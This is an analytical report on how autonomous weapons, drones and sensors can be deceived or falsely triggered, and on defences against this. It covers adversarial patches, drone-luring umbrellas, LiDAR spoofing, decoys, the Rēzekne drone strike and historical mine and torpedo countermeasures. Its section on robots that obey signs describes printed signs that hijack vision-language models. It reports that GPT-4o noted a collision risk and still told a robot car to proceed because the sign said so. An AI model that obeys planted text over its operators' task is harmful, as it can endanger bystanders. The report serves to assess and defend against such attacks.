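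Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report more success. Their outdoor results come from three real cars, filmed from a building at about 40 metres and a drone at about 60 metres. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. Printed patterns reduced the detector's confidence score for the cars to between 20 and 75 per cent of the normal level. If the normal score were 0.9 and the detector reported anything above 0.5, it would miss the car at the lower end of that range but still report it at the upper end. The placement that had worked best in digital images was the less effective one outdoors.

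These outdoor figures may not be new, since Woo and Lee credit their table to a 2022 study by Andrew Du and colleagues. Their digital results, like those for the grey square, show that a pattern can impair detection without being optimised. In one placement, a random pattern cut the detector's average precision from 56 to 20 per cent, while the optimised pattern cut it to 6 per cent.

The difference between the desert and the street probably has a lot to do with height. The number of image points that a pattern covers from side to side is roughly

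image width in points × pattern width ÷ (2 × distance × tan(half the field of view))

In a video image 1,920 pixels wide with a 70-degree field of view, a 1.2-metre patch spans about 41 pixels from 40 metres away, 14 from 120 metres and fewer than two from a kilometre. A car 4.2 metres long still spans nearly 50 pixels from 120 metres. The software can therefore find the car from distances at which the pattern on the patch is blurred. An attack drone gets closer, but at 30 metres per second it covers the last 40 metres in 1.3 seconds, which may be too little time for the pattern to make it miss.

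Practical limits reduce the effect further. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that the easier a camouflage was to apply, the less effective it was. Tests described as "physical" may also use only scale models. *CNCA* (2024), a study of camouflage against vehicle detectors, tested its printed designs on model cars one-twelfth of normal size.

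### Drones that follow a target

Terminal guidance is often simpler than searching a landscape, because the software only has to follow a target already marked. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tried to mislead such software with a printed umbrella. They used consumer drones that film a moving person and keep their distance by keeping the person the same size in the picture. When the person opened the umbrella, the software mistook a small part of it for the whole person. The smaller target looked further away, so the drone flew closer.

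The team made ten flights with each of three commercial models. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. In six flights it came within 9 metres, close enough to catch with a net gun, but it never crashed. The two lighter drones, which follow from only about 2 metres, crashed in six and eight of their ten flights, respectively. With only ten flights per model, six successes are compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 88 per cent.

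Only one of the umbrella designs worked on the commercial drones, whose software the researchers had not seen. In tests on recorded video, the strongest designs averaged 54 per cent against the trackers they were made for and 4 per cent against other trackers. Xie and colleagues also report a 100 per cent success rate for some designs, but in those tests someone moved the drone along the ground by hand.

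Drawing a drone closer does not protect a person it is built to hit. The software abandoned its target for a printed surface, which could matter for weapons, but a drone that dives at an umbrella will probably still hit the person underneath. A switch to a different object would be more useful to a defender and more dangerous to bystanders. *Banshee* (2026) reports such switches in 60 per cent of in-flight attempts against an industrial drone whose software was closed to the researchers. The method used sound to disturb the camera system and needed no visual pattern, so it is closer to sensor spoofing than to adversarial examples in the textbook sense.

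### Laser sensors

LiDAR sensors measure distances by timing reflected laser pulses, and self-driving cars use them to build a three-dimensional picture of the road. An attacker with a laser can corrupt the measurements before any neural network processes them. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, divides them into attacks that inject false objects and attacks that remove real ones.

In earlier physical tests, the targeted vehicles moved at 5 kilometres an hour or less and the attacker was at most 15 metres away. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues targeted a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour from as far as 110 metres away. They hid objects from its sensor with a success rate of at least 96 per cent until the car was 20 metres away, its braking distance at that speed. In another test, a car running real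 self-driving software crashed into a mock vehicle.

This is stronger outdoor evidence than any study of printed patterns provides, but the attack depended on favourable conditions. The road was straight and flat, and the attackers knew the sensor's height. They had to keep their aim for more than five seconds as the car approached. Newer sensors that vary the timing of their pulses also resist the injection of false objects. A diving drone would be harder to follow than a car on a road, and few of the drones and missiles in the recorded incidents are likely to depend on LiDAR, so the result applies more directly to armed ground vehicles.

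### Robots that obey signs

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in words, which other software can turn into movements. Because it can read, it may treat a sign in front of the camera as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download. The drone results in the table are for images that the researchers had not used when designing the signs. The columns headed "no sign" show how often the model chose the attacker's preferred answer when there was no sign.

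| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a safe roof to land on | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone looking for a particular police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Small robot car, printed sign on the obstacle ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Small robot car, printed sign beside its path | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

Printing weakened the signs much less than the patches, probably because designers want vision-language models to read text at odd angles and in poor light. The attackers did not need a copy of the model, but they knew its task and instructions and could try out signs in advance. Some plainly worded signs failed. In one successful test, GPT-4o noted that the robot car might hit something and then told it to proceed because of the instruction on the sign.

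Ignoring all text would not solve the problem. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a driving model that turned right because of an advertisement and, in another scene, drove past a "Road Closed" sign. The researchers made these scenes by editing real street images. Both models that Burbano and colleagues studied are now old, so the percentages from that study are a poor guide to current models.

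The search for the police car is the task most like targeting. False lettering made the software mistake a civilian car for the police car, and a weapon that made the same mistake could kill civilians. False markings might fool a human observer too, and armies used them long before computers, but a label can also cause mistakes that no person would make. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an experiment in which a paper label reading "iPod" made software identify an apple as an iPod. The article suggests that a robot clearing explosives might pass over a bomb labelled "soccer ball". No weapon known to be in service appears to choose its targets with a model that takes instructions from signs, so for now these results are a warning to designers.

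### Decoys, paint and tyres

In practice, armies mostly use older and simpler methods. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that, according to Ukrainian officials, wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drone crews had seen the copies and passed on their positions, so the decoys had fooled people. Russia has painted the outlines of aircraft on airfields and of ships on quays. British defence intelligence judged that the painted ships were probably meant to confuse drone operators.

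The tyres that Russia laid on its bombers are more likely to have been meant to deceive machines. They appeared in satellite images of Engels air base in 2023, and some observers thought they were protection against small drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave another explanation at a public event, saying that tyres on an aircraft's wings make it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise it as an aircraft.

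Her explanation is plausible, since a person would still recognise a bomber with tyres on it. But she was describing another country's intentions and offered no test results. Without using machine learning, some missiles compare their camera's view with a stored picture, and tyres could disrupt that comparison too. Tyres might also blur the aircraft's outline in infrared. Footage of Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 shows tyres on some of the aircraft the drones reached, but human pilots helped guide those drones, so the attack did not test whether tyres work against software.

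The best-known case of troops defeating recognition software comes from an American exercise. Paul Scharre describes it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), relying on an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a robot's software to detect people by having Marines walk around it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two crept forward under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

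| Measure | Would it fool a person? | Does it exploit machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden rocket launchers | Yes, from a distance | No, though it may fool software as well |
| Painted aircraft and ships | Perhaps, in a poor image | Not necessarily |
| Tyres on bombers | No | Possibly, if Moore is right |
| Marines under a box | Unlikely | Yes, through gaps in the training data |

The Marines did not have a copy of the network or compute a pattern to fool it. They guessed that the software had learned to recognise people who walk upright, so they moved in other ways. The story is one official's recollection of a single prototype, and engineers could add somersaults and boxes to the next round of training. But it suggests that an opponent may not need laboratory methods, because a recogniser can fail on anything its designers did not think to include in its training.

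A recogniser can also fail when nobody is trying to deceive it, as may have happened at Rēzekne. In October 2020, according to Popular Science, a company presented software that it said could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the company's video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. The example comes from a report by the UN's disarmament research institute, which warns that battlefield data will always vary more than the data engineers use for training and testing.

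### Would a pattern work on a battlefield?

Amoroso and colleagues argued in 2022 that cheap and successful experiments were preparing the way for deliberate attacks of this kind in war. That year, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that "the real-world threat posed by adversarial examples may be overstated". The aerial studies since then mostly support Hartnett and colleagues' view for printed patterns seen from a height. They provide less evidence about drones at close range. The work on signs and laser sensors shows that other ways of deceiving a machine can work outdoors.

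Nearly all the strong results with patterns required the attacker to have a copy of the network. This is plausible in war, because armies capture each other's drones, and Xie and colleagues assume that an attacker could buy a drone and extract its software. But the drone's owner can replace the software, and a pattern made for the old version may then be useless. The army using the pattern would have to reprint it for all its vehicles, while a camouflage net would still work. If the enemy has several kinds of drone with different software, one pattern is unlikely to work against all of them.

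Infrared cameras are also harder to deceive with printed patterns. They record heat instead of colour, so a pattern largely disappears if all its parts are at the same temperature. The aerial studies described here used ordinary colour images, but many military drones carry thermal cameras for use at night. A weapon with several sensors would be harder still to deceive.

A pattern would also have to work better than other methods. Hartnett and colleagues point out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign or knock it down. Similarly, a crew that wants to hide a tank can use nets, smoke or a barn, all of which work against people as well as software. A brightly printed pattern might hide a tank from the software but attract a human drone pilot's attention.

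There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an optimised adversarial pattern being used on the battlefield. As with takeovers, any such use could have been kept secret. But a pattern has to be visible to work, and drones in Ukraine have filmed thousands of vehicles from close range. If printed patterns were common there, someone would probably have noticed them. They could become more attractive if more drones search for targets without an operator, since a vehicle would then have to fool only the software.

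## Making a weapon fire at the wrong thing or the wrong time

Something that matches a weapon's trigger condition, such as a magnetic field of a certain strength or a shape that looks like a fuel tank, can make it fire without any orders or change of course. The best-documented cases of deliberate triggering are old and involve simple weapons or human crews. Many of the more recent cases are accidents, in which a weapon or its crew fired because of wrong data that nobody had falsified. These accidents show which conditions the wrong object can meet. To exploit the same weakness on purpose, an adversary would also have to know the condition and be able to meet it at a chosen time and place.

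### The oil depot at Rēzekne

The strike on the Latvian oil depot on 7 May 2026 may have been an accident of this kind. Drones crossed into Latvia from Russia before dawn. The police took a call about smoke at the depot at about 3.30 a.m., according to thepublic.info's *Russia attacked Latvia with two drones*. Firefighters found four damaged tanks, all empty, and put out a smouldering patch of about 30 square metres. Residents said the warning on their phones came about an hour after they heard drones overhead.

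That detail comes from Latvian public media coverage reproduced in EPP Group's *More drones crash in Latvia on the morning of May 7*. The coverage also quotes Modris Kairišs, head of the Latvian armed forces' centre for autonomous systems. After visiting the site and watching video of the crash, he said that the drone had definitely carried a warhead, but that it was too early to name its type or origin. Defence Blog's *Ukrainian-type strike drone crashes in Latvia* reports that the wreckage shown in images closely resembled the FP-1, a Ukrainian long-range strike drone. Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed on 10 May that his country had launched the drones, as Höller reported.

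Published accounts disagree about how many drones there were, mostly because they date from different stages of the search. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026) reports that three drones entered the country, two crashed there and one left. At that point, searchers had found debris only at the depot and were still looking for the second crash site, which officials thought was near Viļāni, west of Rēzekne. On 8 May the State Police concluded from the scene, a preliminary examination of the wreckage and other unspecified information that the second drone had also hit the depot, according to BB.LV's *The second drone has been found* (2026). Two weeks later, Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) still reported only one drone at the depot.

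The dates are easier to reconcile. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* places the crashes on 7 and 8 May, but police found that both drones struck on 7 May, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Latvia*. The later date is probably the date of the announcement. Reuters' *2 Drones from Russia Crash in Latvia, Damage Oil Storage Facility* (2026) puts the distance from the Russian border at about 40 kilometres, while Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) puts it at nearly 50.

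The count of three drones may be too low. Officials first said that radar had identified the drones and that the forces had held their fire for safety reasons. The commander of the armed forces, Kaspars Pudāns, later acknowledged that the drones had entered at different times and that sensors had missed the first one, according to *Ukrainian drones crashing in Latvia trigger a government crisis* (Potapkin, 2026). The sensors may have missed others too. BB.LV mentions a Russian claim that five drones disappeared near Rēzekne, but gives no evidence for it.

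### Why the tanks?

Kairišs offered an explanation on the day of the strike. He said long-range drones have "the germs of artificial intelligence" and search for targets programmed into them, and that the tanks at Rēzekne looked like targets in Russia. A lost drone would not tell a forest on one side of the border from one on the other.

When Kairišs said this, the authorities knew of only one drone at the depot. The discovery of the second therefore gives his idea some support, since he had not come up with it to explain two drones. He made the connection himself on 22 May, when he pointed out that both drones had the same point of impact. But European Pravda described his suggestion as one of several possible explanations, without official confirmation, and Kyiv Post reported that officials had no direct confirmation of why both drones came down in nearly the same place. The Kyiv Post headline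 also goes further than Kairišs did. He suggested only that artificial intelligence might have chosen what the drones hit after interference had led them astray, not that it had redirected them.

The obvious alternative is chance. Suppose that a stray drone comes down at random in a square 30 kilometres across, and that the depot takes up a square 300 metres across. The chance of a hit is

0.3² ÷ 30² = 0.0001

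or one in 10,000. If the two drones fell independently, the chance that both hit the depot is one in 100 million. They may not have been independent, however. Two drones with the same route and the same navigation error would come down close together anyway, so the chance that both hit could be nearly as high as the chance for one. There have also been many stray drones. Novaya Gazeta Europe counts at least 24 incidents in the Baltic states since the start of 2025. If each had ended in a crash with the same odds of hitting a fuel depot, the chance of at least one hit would still be only about 0.24 per cent. The sizes are guesses, but chance looks like a poor explanation unless they are very wrong.

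| Explanation | Why the same place twice? | Why fuel tanks? | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard recognition | Both drones had similar software and came near the same tanks | They looked like the intended target | Software from the wreckage, or Ukraine's record of what it loaded |
| Chance | A shared route and error, or coincidence | Coincidence | Signs of an uncontrolled fall, such as an engine failure or an empty fuel tank |
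| A false position that shifted both drones' programmed target by the same amount | Same coordinates, same shift | Coincidence | Recordings of the false signal, and planned coordinates that match the shift |
| Russian steering to the depot | Russia chose it | Russia chose it | Signals that followed each drone's real movements |
| Captured or third-party drones | The attacker programmed the depot's coordinates | The attacker chose it | Serial numbers, and a gap in Ukraine's launch records |
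| A Ukrainian mistake in planning or remote control | Both drones had the same wrong instructions, or an operator misread the video | The operator or planner wanted fuel tanks | Mission files or records of a video link |

Latvian officials said on 7 May that the drones might have been captured Ukrainian ones, and Kairišs mentioned third-party drones. Ukraine's admission makes both unlikely, because it had good reason not to accept blame for bombing a friendly country. Russia's defence ministry accused Ukraine of using Latvian airspace to attack civilian sites in St Petersburg, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026). Latvia and Ukraine deny this, and even if true, it would explain only why the drones were in Latvia, not why they hit a Latvian depot.

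Of the remaining explanations, recognition is the simplest that accounts for both the repeated impact and the choice of tanks. It also works with almost any cause of the navigation error, because the interference only had to bring the drones close enough for their cameras to see the depot. The drones wouldn't have needed a neural network, since software that compares the camera's view with a stored picture might make the same mistake. The tanks being empty wouldn't have prevented it, because an empty tank looks much like a full one to an ordinary camera. Russian steering would account for the same facts, but it would require precise control of two separate drones, and there is no public evidence of such control. Recognition is therefore more likely than any other single explanation, but nobody has published evidence that these particular drones had the software.

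In the most similar incident, another stray drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia in March. Software looking for industrial targets might explain this strike too, but a chimney is tall enough for a low-flying drone to hit by accident. Estonian prosecutors closed their investigation in October because the collision and explosion had destroyed too much of the drone to establish its origin, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026).

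### What the Latvian inquiries published

The police passed the Rēzekne case to the State Security Service, which has apparently published no finding on why the drones hit the tanks. A separate army inspection, which ended by July, found some shortcomings but led to no disciplinary penalties, according to nra.lv's *Dronu incidents Rēzeknē; atklāta jauna informācija, ko nedrīkst publicēt*. The final report is classified because the inspectors analysed secret documents and operating procedures. The inspection covered the armed forces' response, so even the full report might not explain what the drones did. In LA.LV's *Melnis*, the defence minister acknowledged that the armed forces had warned several times of their limited ability to detect and identify drones.

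A trial is unlikely to reveal more. Latvia's prosecutor general, Armīns Meisters, said in an interview published on 5 December that the drone investigations were meant to record what had happened and secure evidence, not to bring charges (nra.lv, *"Apsūdzības diez vai būs..." Armīns Meisters komentē dronu incidentu Latvijā*).

Latvia may also know more than it wants to publish. After another Ukrainian drone was shot down over Latvia in August, the country's armed forces withheld the model so as not to affect Ukraine's operations, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026). That concern would be even stronger for targeting software. Ukraine could probably settle the question, since it knows what its engineers installed and which targets they loaded, but if it published this, Russia would learn what its decoys should look like.

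### Mines, torpedoes and decoy aircraft

Navies have been triggering each other's weapons since long before neural networks existed. In November 1939 a German aircraft dropped a magnetic mine on mudflats in the Thames estuary, where a British team took it apart and learned what set it off. Within months, pairs of British ships were towing long floating cables and passing pulses of electric current through the seawater between the cables. The current produced a magnetic field like a large ship's, which detonated the mines at a safe distance.

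German designers responded to minesweeping by making their mines harder to set off. Some mines ignored the first several ships, so sweepers had to cover the same water repeatedly. Others fired only when they detected both noise and magnetism. The mines that Germany laid off Normandy in 1944 responded to the drop in water pressure beneath a moving ship, which the Allies had no practical way to imitate with anything smaller than a ship. Triggering a weapon falsely may be impossible if only its real target can meet the condition for firing.

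Homing torpedoes had a similar weakness. In September 1943 German submarines began to use a torpedo that steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers. Allied escorts were soon towing noise-makers that were louder than their own engines, so the torpedo steered towards the noise-maker instead. The noise also made it harder for the escorts to hear submarines. German crews had orders to dive and stay quiet after firing, in case the torpedo turned back towards them. After the first convoy battle with the new weapon, the German navy believed it had sunk 12 escorts, but it had sunk only three. The crews were under water and had mostly heard explosions without seeing what had exploded.

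In both of these cases the weapon acted alone, whereas decoy aircraft have mainly fooled people. On 9 June 1982, over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, Israel sent in drones that looked like attacking aircraft on Syrian radar. Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired, which showed Israel where the batteries were and used up missiles that took time to replace. Israeli forces then destroyed most of the 19 batteries in a single day. The drones were only partly responsible, because Israel had other advantages, including jamming and months of reconnaissance.

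Azerbaijan used the same idea against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. It converted An-2 biplanes, a 1940s Soviet design, to fly without a pilot, and Armenian batteries that fired at them gave away their positions to more modern drones overhead. Armenian footage shows some of the biplanes being hit, but there is no reliable public count of the batteries Armenia lost as a result. In both wars, a real object was flying towards the battery and the crew misjudged only its value, so the attackers did not have to falsify a radar reading.

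### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft without any enemy deception, killing three airmen. On the night of 22–23 March, one battery hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because of how it was flying. The classification criteria were very broad because they had to cover many kinds of missile from around the world.

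Other checks might have saved the Tornado's crew. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was not working, probably because of a power failure. The battery was missing some of its communications equipment, so its operators lacked other units' wider picture of the airspace. They believed the missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

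A false track seems to have played a larger part on 2 April, when Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The American military said publicly that Patriot operators had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives a more complicated account, in which the system showed a ballistic missile track that matched nothing in the sky, probably because of interference between Patriot radars operating close together. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready but did not order them to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it launched as soon as they were ready. There was no missile at the predicted position, and the interceptors' seekers picked up the F/A-18.

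If Scharre is right, the deadly error resulted from a false track, a battery on automatic and a real aircraft in the wrong place, and did not depend on the aircraft resembling a missile. An adversary able to create a false track could in principle exploit the same weakness, but the accident does not show that anyone could have created one, let alone while an aircraft was nearby.

Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot mistakenly fired on a Patriot radar after the jet's instruments warned that a hostile radar had locked on. The shot damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

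The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. The batteries could therefore have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations and a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake each time, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)²·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

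The error rate is invented, but it shows why a system can look extremely reliable in tests and still shoot down a friendly aircraft within weeks. The batteries also did the job the army had bought them for: they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board judged at least eight of those engagements successful.

### Syria's false alarm and the phantom warships

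Early on 17 April 2018, three days after American, British and French missile strikes on Syria, Syrian state media reported that air defences had shot down missiles over Homs province. Later that day, a Syrian military source said there had been no attack and that a false alarm had caused the batteries to fire. An unnamed commander in the alliance supporting the Syrian government told a news agency that Israel and the United States had carried out a joint electronic attack on Syria's radar network. The Pentagon said it had not been operating in the area.

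If the accusation could be proved, this would be the most relevant modern case, because an adversary would have made an air-defence network fire at nothing. But the commander published no radar recordings, and his side had an interest in blaming an enemy for an embarrassing mistake. Crews who had just been through one missile attack and expected another might have fired at a flock of birds. The alarm shows that Syria's air defences could fire without a real target, but it is not good evidence that anyone made them do it.

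Falsified positions of warships are better documented, but no weapon is known to have fired because of them. On the night of 18–19 June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* leaving Odesa and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa throughout. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who studied ship-tracking data for two environmental groups, found false tracks for nearly 100 warships dating back to the previous year. The false messages appeared in data attributed to shore stations but not in satellite data, which suggests someone may have fed them into tracking services without broadcasting them by radio.

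If so, a ship or coastal battery near Sevastopol would have received nothing. Even if the tracks had really been broadcast, the Russian navy could easily have checked them, because its radar would have shown empty water. The tracks were more likely to mislead journalists, politicians and the public than a weapon. They could still have done harm, since *Defender* did sail close to Crimea a few days later, and Russia said it had fired warning shots.

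### What the cases have in common

The weapons in these cases responded to a few features of a target, and something else had the same features. The table includes Rēzekne on the assumption that Kairišs is right.

| Case | What it took to cause an attack | Time available to check | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mine | A strong enough magnetic field | None | None |
| Homing torpedo | Propeller-like noise | The few minutes of its run | None |
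| Air defences in 1982 and 2020 | A radar echo that looked worth a missile | Probably minutes or less | The crew's judgement |
| Patriot and the Tornado | A flight path like that of a missile | About a minute | A transponder, which had failed |
| Drones at Rēzekne | Objects that looked like fuel tanks | The last part of the flight | Position, which was already wrong |

Time pressure does not explain all of these incidents. A mine can wait for months, and its designers can make it wait for a second ship, as the Germans did. Time matters most where a person is supposed to intervene. If that person has only a minute to decide and sees only what the system displays, they are likely to approve its mistakes along with its correct decisions.

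The lack of an independent check is a better explanation. A rule that forbade attacks outside Russia might not have protected Rēzekne, because the drones could not have applied it without an accurate position. A second sensor likewise adds little if it relies on the first or if the same thing disables both.

Latvia's rules that night provided a better check against firing at the wrong thing, but they also made drones harder to shoot down. NATO fighters could engage a drone only after identifying it by sight and making sure that firing would not endanger civilians, and they shot down nothing. During another alert that May, allied jets searched the places where an object might have been and found no target. The Latvian National Armed Forces noted afterwards that radars and other sensors had previously picked up things that were no military threat. An automated battery with orders to fire on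 every such contact would have hit more drones, but sooner or later it would also have hit something other than a drone.

### A false attack from a neighbour

Suppose that countries A and B are close to war, and that a third country, C, wants to make them fight. A has an automated air-defence battery near the border. C tries to make the battery detect an attack from B that is not happening. For the battery to fire and hit something belonging to B, all of the following would have to be true:

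- A has set the battery to fire automatically, or its crew approves whatever the display recommends.
- C knows roughly what the battery treats as an attack.
- C can make that attack appear in the data the battery uses for firing. False AIS tracks of ships would not be enough.
- Any other sensor or unit that the battery consults agrees with the false data or is out of contact.
- The false attack lasts long enough for the battery to fire, and nobody at A stops it first.
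- Something that belongs to B is close enough for the interceptors to hit.

People tend to overlook the last condition. Air defences shoot at the incoming object, not at the country that supposedly sent it, so a false missile normally makes them fire real missiles at empty sky. That would be alarming and expensive, but it would not kill anyone in B. The F/A-18 pilot died because his aircraft was nearby. In September 2018, a Syrian battery firing during an Israeli air raid hit a Russian reconnaissance aircraft instead, killing all 15 people on board.

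A system that automatically returned fire would be more dangerous. Armies already use radars that trace a shell's path backwards to find where it was fired. If such a radar could order a strike without a person's approval, a false shell would give it a real place in B to attack, and C would no longer need anything to be in the air.

Six conditions make success look unlikely. If each had an even chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance of meeting them all would be

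0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

or less than 2 per cent. C could try again, though, and 20 independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 27 per cent. But the attempts would probably not be independent. If A always compares the battery's data with a second radar that C cannot deceive, the twentieth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first, and A will have had 19 chances to notice that something is wrong. If A has no such check, C may need only a few attempts.

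No public case appears to show a third country doing this. Even the unnamed commander who blamed Syria's false alarm on an electronic attack accused Israel and the United States, both open opponents of the Syrian government, rather than an outsider posing as one of them. The record also suggests that C would do better to use a real aircraft than a false signal, as Israel and Azerbaijan did with their decoys, because a real aircraft appears on every radar that scans for it. On 7 May, Latvian officials refused to rule out something similar, that Russia had sent captured Ukrainian drones across the border as a provocation. Nothing published since suggests that it did, but doing so would not have required Russia to deceive any of Latvia's sensors.

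## Defences, and whether autonomy is one of them

In the recorded cases, interference tended to do the least harm when someone had information from a source that the interference hadn't affected. For instance, the safety pilot in the Texas helicopter trial could see the aircraft sinking. Many defences for autonomous weapons are meant to give the weapon itself a second source of information. Others make false inputs harder to produce or limit what a deceived weapon can do.

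Armed forces publish little about how well these defences work in war. Bor (2026), in *Autonóm drónrendszerek kiberbiztonsága*, reviewed research on drone security since 2019 and recommended combining many measures, including encryption, several satellite receivers backed by inertial navigation, and intrusion-detection software. Each measure covers only some kinds of interference, so layering them makes sense, but listing them doesn't show how much protection they provide together.

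### Navigation

Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast proof that their civilian navigation messages are genuine, a service the EU declared operational in July 2025. Each satellite sends its message with a short code, calculated from the message and a secret key, and releases the key a little later. The receiver stores the message and code, then checks that they match the key and that the key belongs to a series it can verify. A forger would need the key before its release to create a message that passes these checks.

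An authentication code in a satellite navigation signal verifies the message's contents, such as the satellite's orbit. It gives much weaker assurance about the signal's arrival time, which receivers use to calculate position. Encrypted military signals protect the timing better, but both kinds of signal can still be jammed.

Special antennas do help against jamming. An array combines several small antennas, and a signal reaches each of them at a slightly different moment depending on where it comes from. By adjusting and adding their outputs, a processor can cancel whatever arrives from a jammer's direction and keep most of the rest. Suppose that an array weakens a jammer's signal a thousandfold. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so the jammer would have to come closer by a factor of

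√1,000 ≈ 32

and one that used to work from 50 kilometres away would now have to be within about 1.6 kilometres. An array can also expose spoofing, because real satellite signals come from all over the sky and false ones from a single transmitter do not.

Ukrainian specialists who examine the wreckage of Russian attack drones have found antenna arrays growing from four elements in earlier models to 16 in 2025. Russia's continued spending on larger arrays suggests that they help and that the smaller ones were not enough. An array can cancel signals from only a limited number of directions at once, and it adds cost and weight to a weapon that is meant to be cheap.

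Inertial navigation gives the weapon something to compare its satellite fixes with. A simple check rejects a fix if

distance between the fix and the inertial estimate > *k* × expected inertial error

where *k* is a safety margin that the designers choose. Such a check would catch a sudden jump to Peru, but it becomes looser as the inertial error grows. With a constant acceleration error, it is a hundred times looser after ten minutes than after one. The yacht trial is a reminder that gradual errors are harder to notice than jumps.

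Visual navigation can correct this drift without any radio signal. A camera photographs the ground, and software looks for the same features in stored images. Older cruise missiles also measured the height of the ground beneath them and matched the profile to a map. The error in these methods doesn't build up with time, and changing a whole landscape is much harder than imitating a satellite. But they need a landscape with features. Rick Atkinson's history of the 1991 Gulf War, *Crusade* (1993), describes American planners sending cruise missiles over the mountains of Iran because the Iraqi desert was too flat for the missiles to navigate by. Open sea causes the same problem, and snow and cloud can hide features.

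Ground-based radio systems are another alternative, with transmitters that are much closer than satellites and far more powerful. RNTF, which campaigns for such alternatives, says that Russia's Chayka system still covers Ukraine and that both sides use it for some purposes. It cites a Stanford professor who considers such signals exceptionally hard to jam or spoof. If so, it is odd that some of Russia's most advanced weapons apparently do not use them, as RNTF itself points out. One possible reason is that these systems can be wrong by tens or hundreds of metres. That is accurate enough to expose a false position that is in another country, but not to hit a particular building. The transmitters are also large and fixed, so an enemy can bomb them.

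### Recognition

The standard way to make a recogniser harder to deceive is adversarial training, in which engineers train it on deceptive images as well as ordinary ones. For each training image *x*, the procedure looks for the small change δ that causes the largest error, and then adjusts the network's weights to reduce that error:

choose weights to minimise the average of [ largest error on *x* + δ, for any δ within the limit ε ]

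Madry and colleagues tested adversarial training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), using small pictures in ten categories, including trucks and aircraft. A network with ordinary training was right about 95 per cent of the time on unaltered pictures but less than 4 per cent of the time on deceptive ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy on deceptive pictures to 46 per cent but lowered it on unaltered ones to 87 per cent. By 2024 other researchers had reached about 74 per cent on deceptive versions of the same pictures.

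The method works, but it makes the recogniser somewhat less accurate in normal use, and it mainly protects against the kinds of change the engineers included in training. For example, a network trained to resist faint changes in brightness may still fail to recognise a Marine doing somersaults.

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019, the software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the answer that the network gives most often. If that answer wins a share *p* of the copies, no change to the original image smaller than

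*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.977, *R* is about 0.5. On a standard collection of photographs, the method gave a correct answer with a guarantee of that size for 49 per cent of the pictures.

A guarantee of 0.5 is very small in practice. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the individual changes, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An image of 224 by 224 points contains 150,528 numbers, so if the change is spread evenly, each number can move by only

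0.5 ÷ √150,528 ≈ 0.0013

or about a third of one step of brightness. The guarantee would not even cover a single point turning from black to white, let alone a printed patch.

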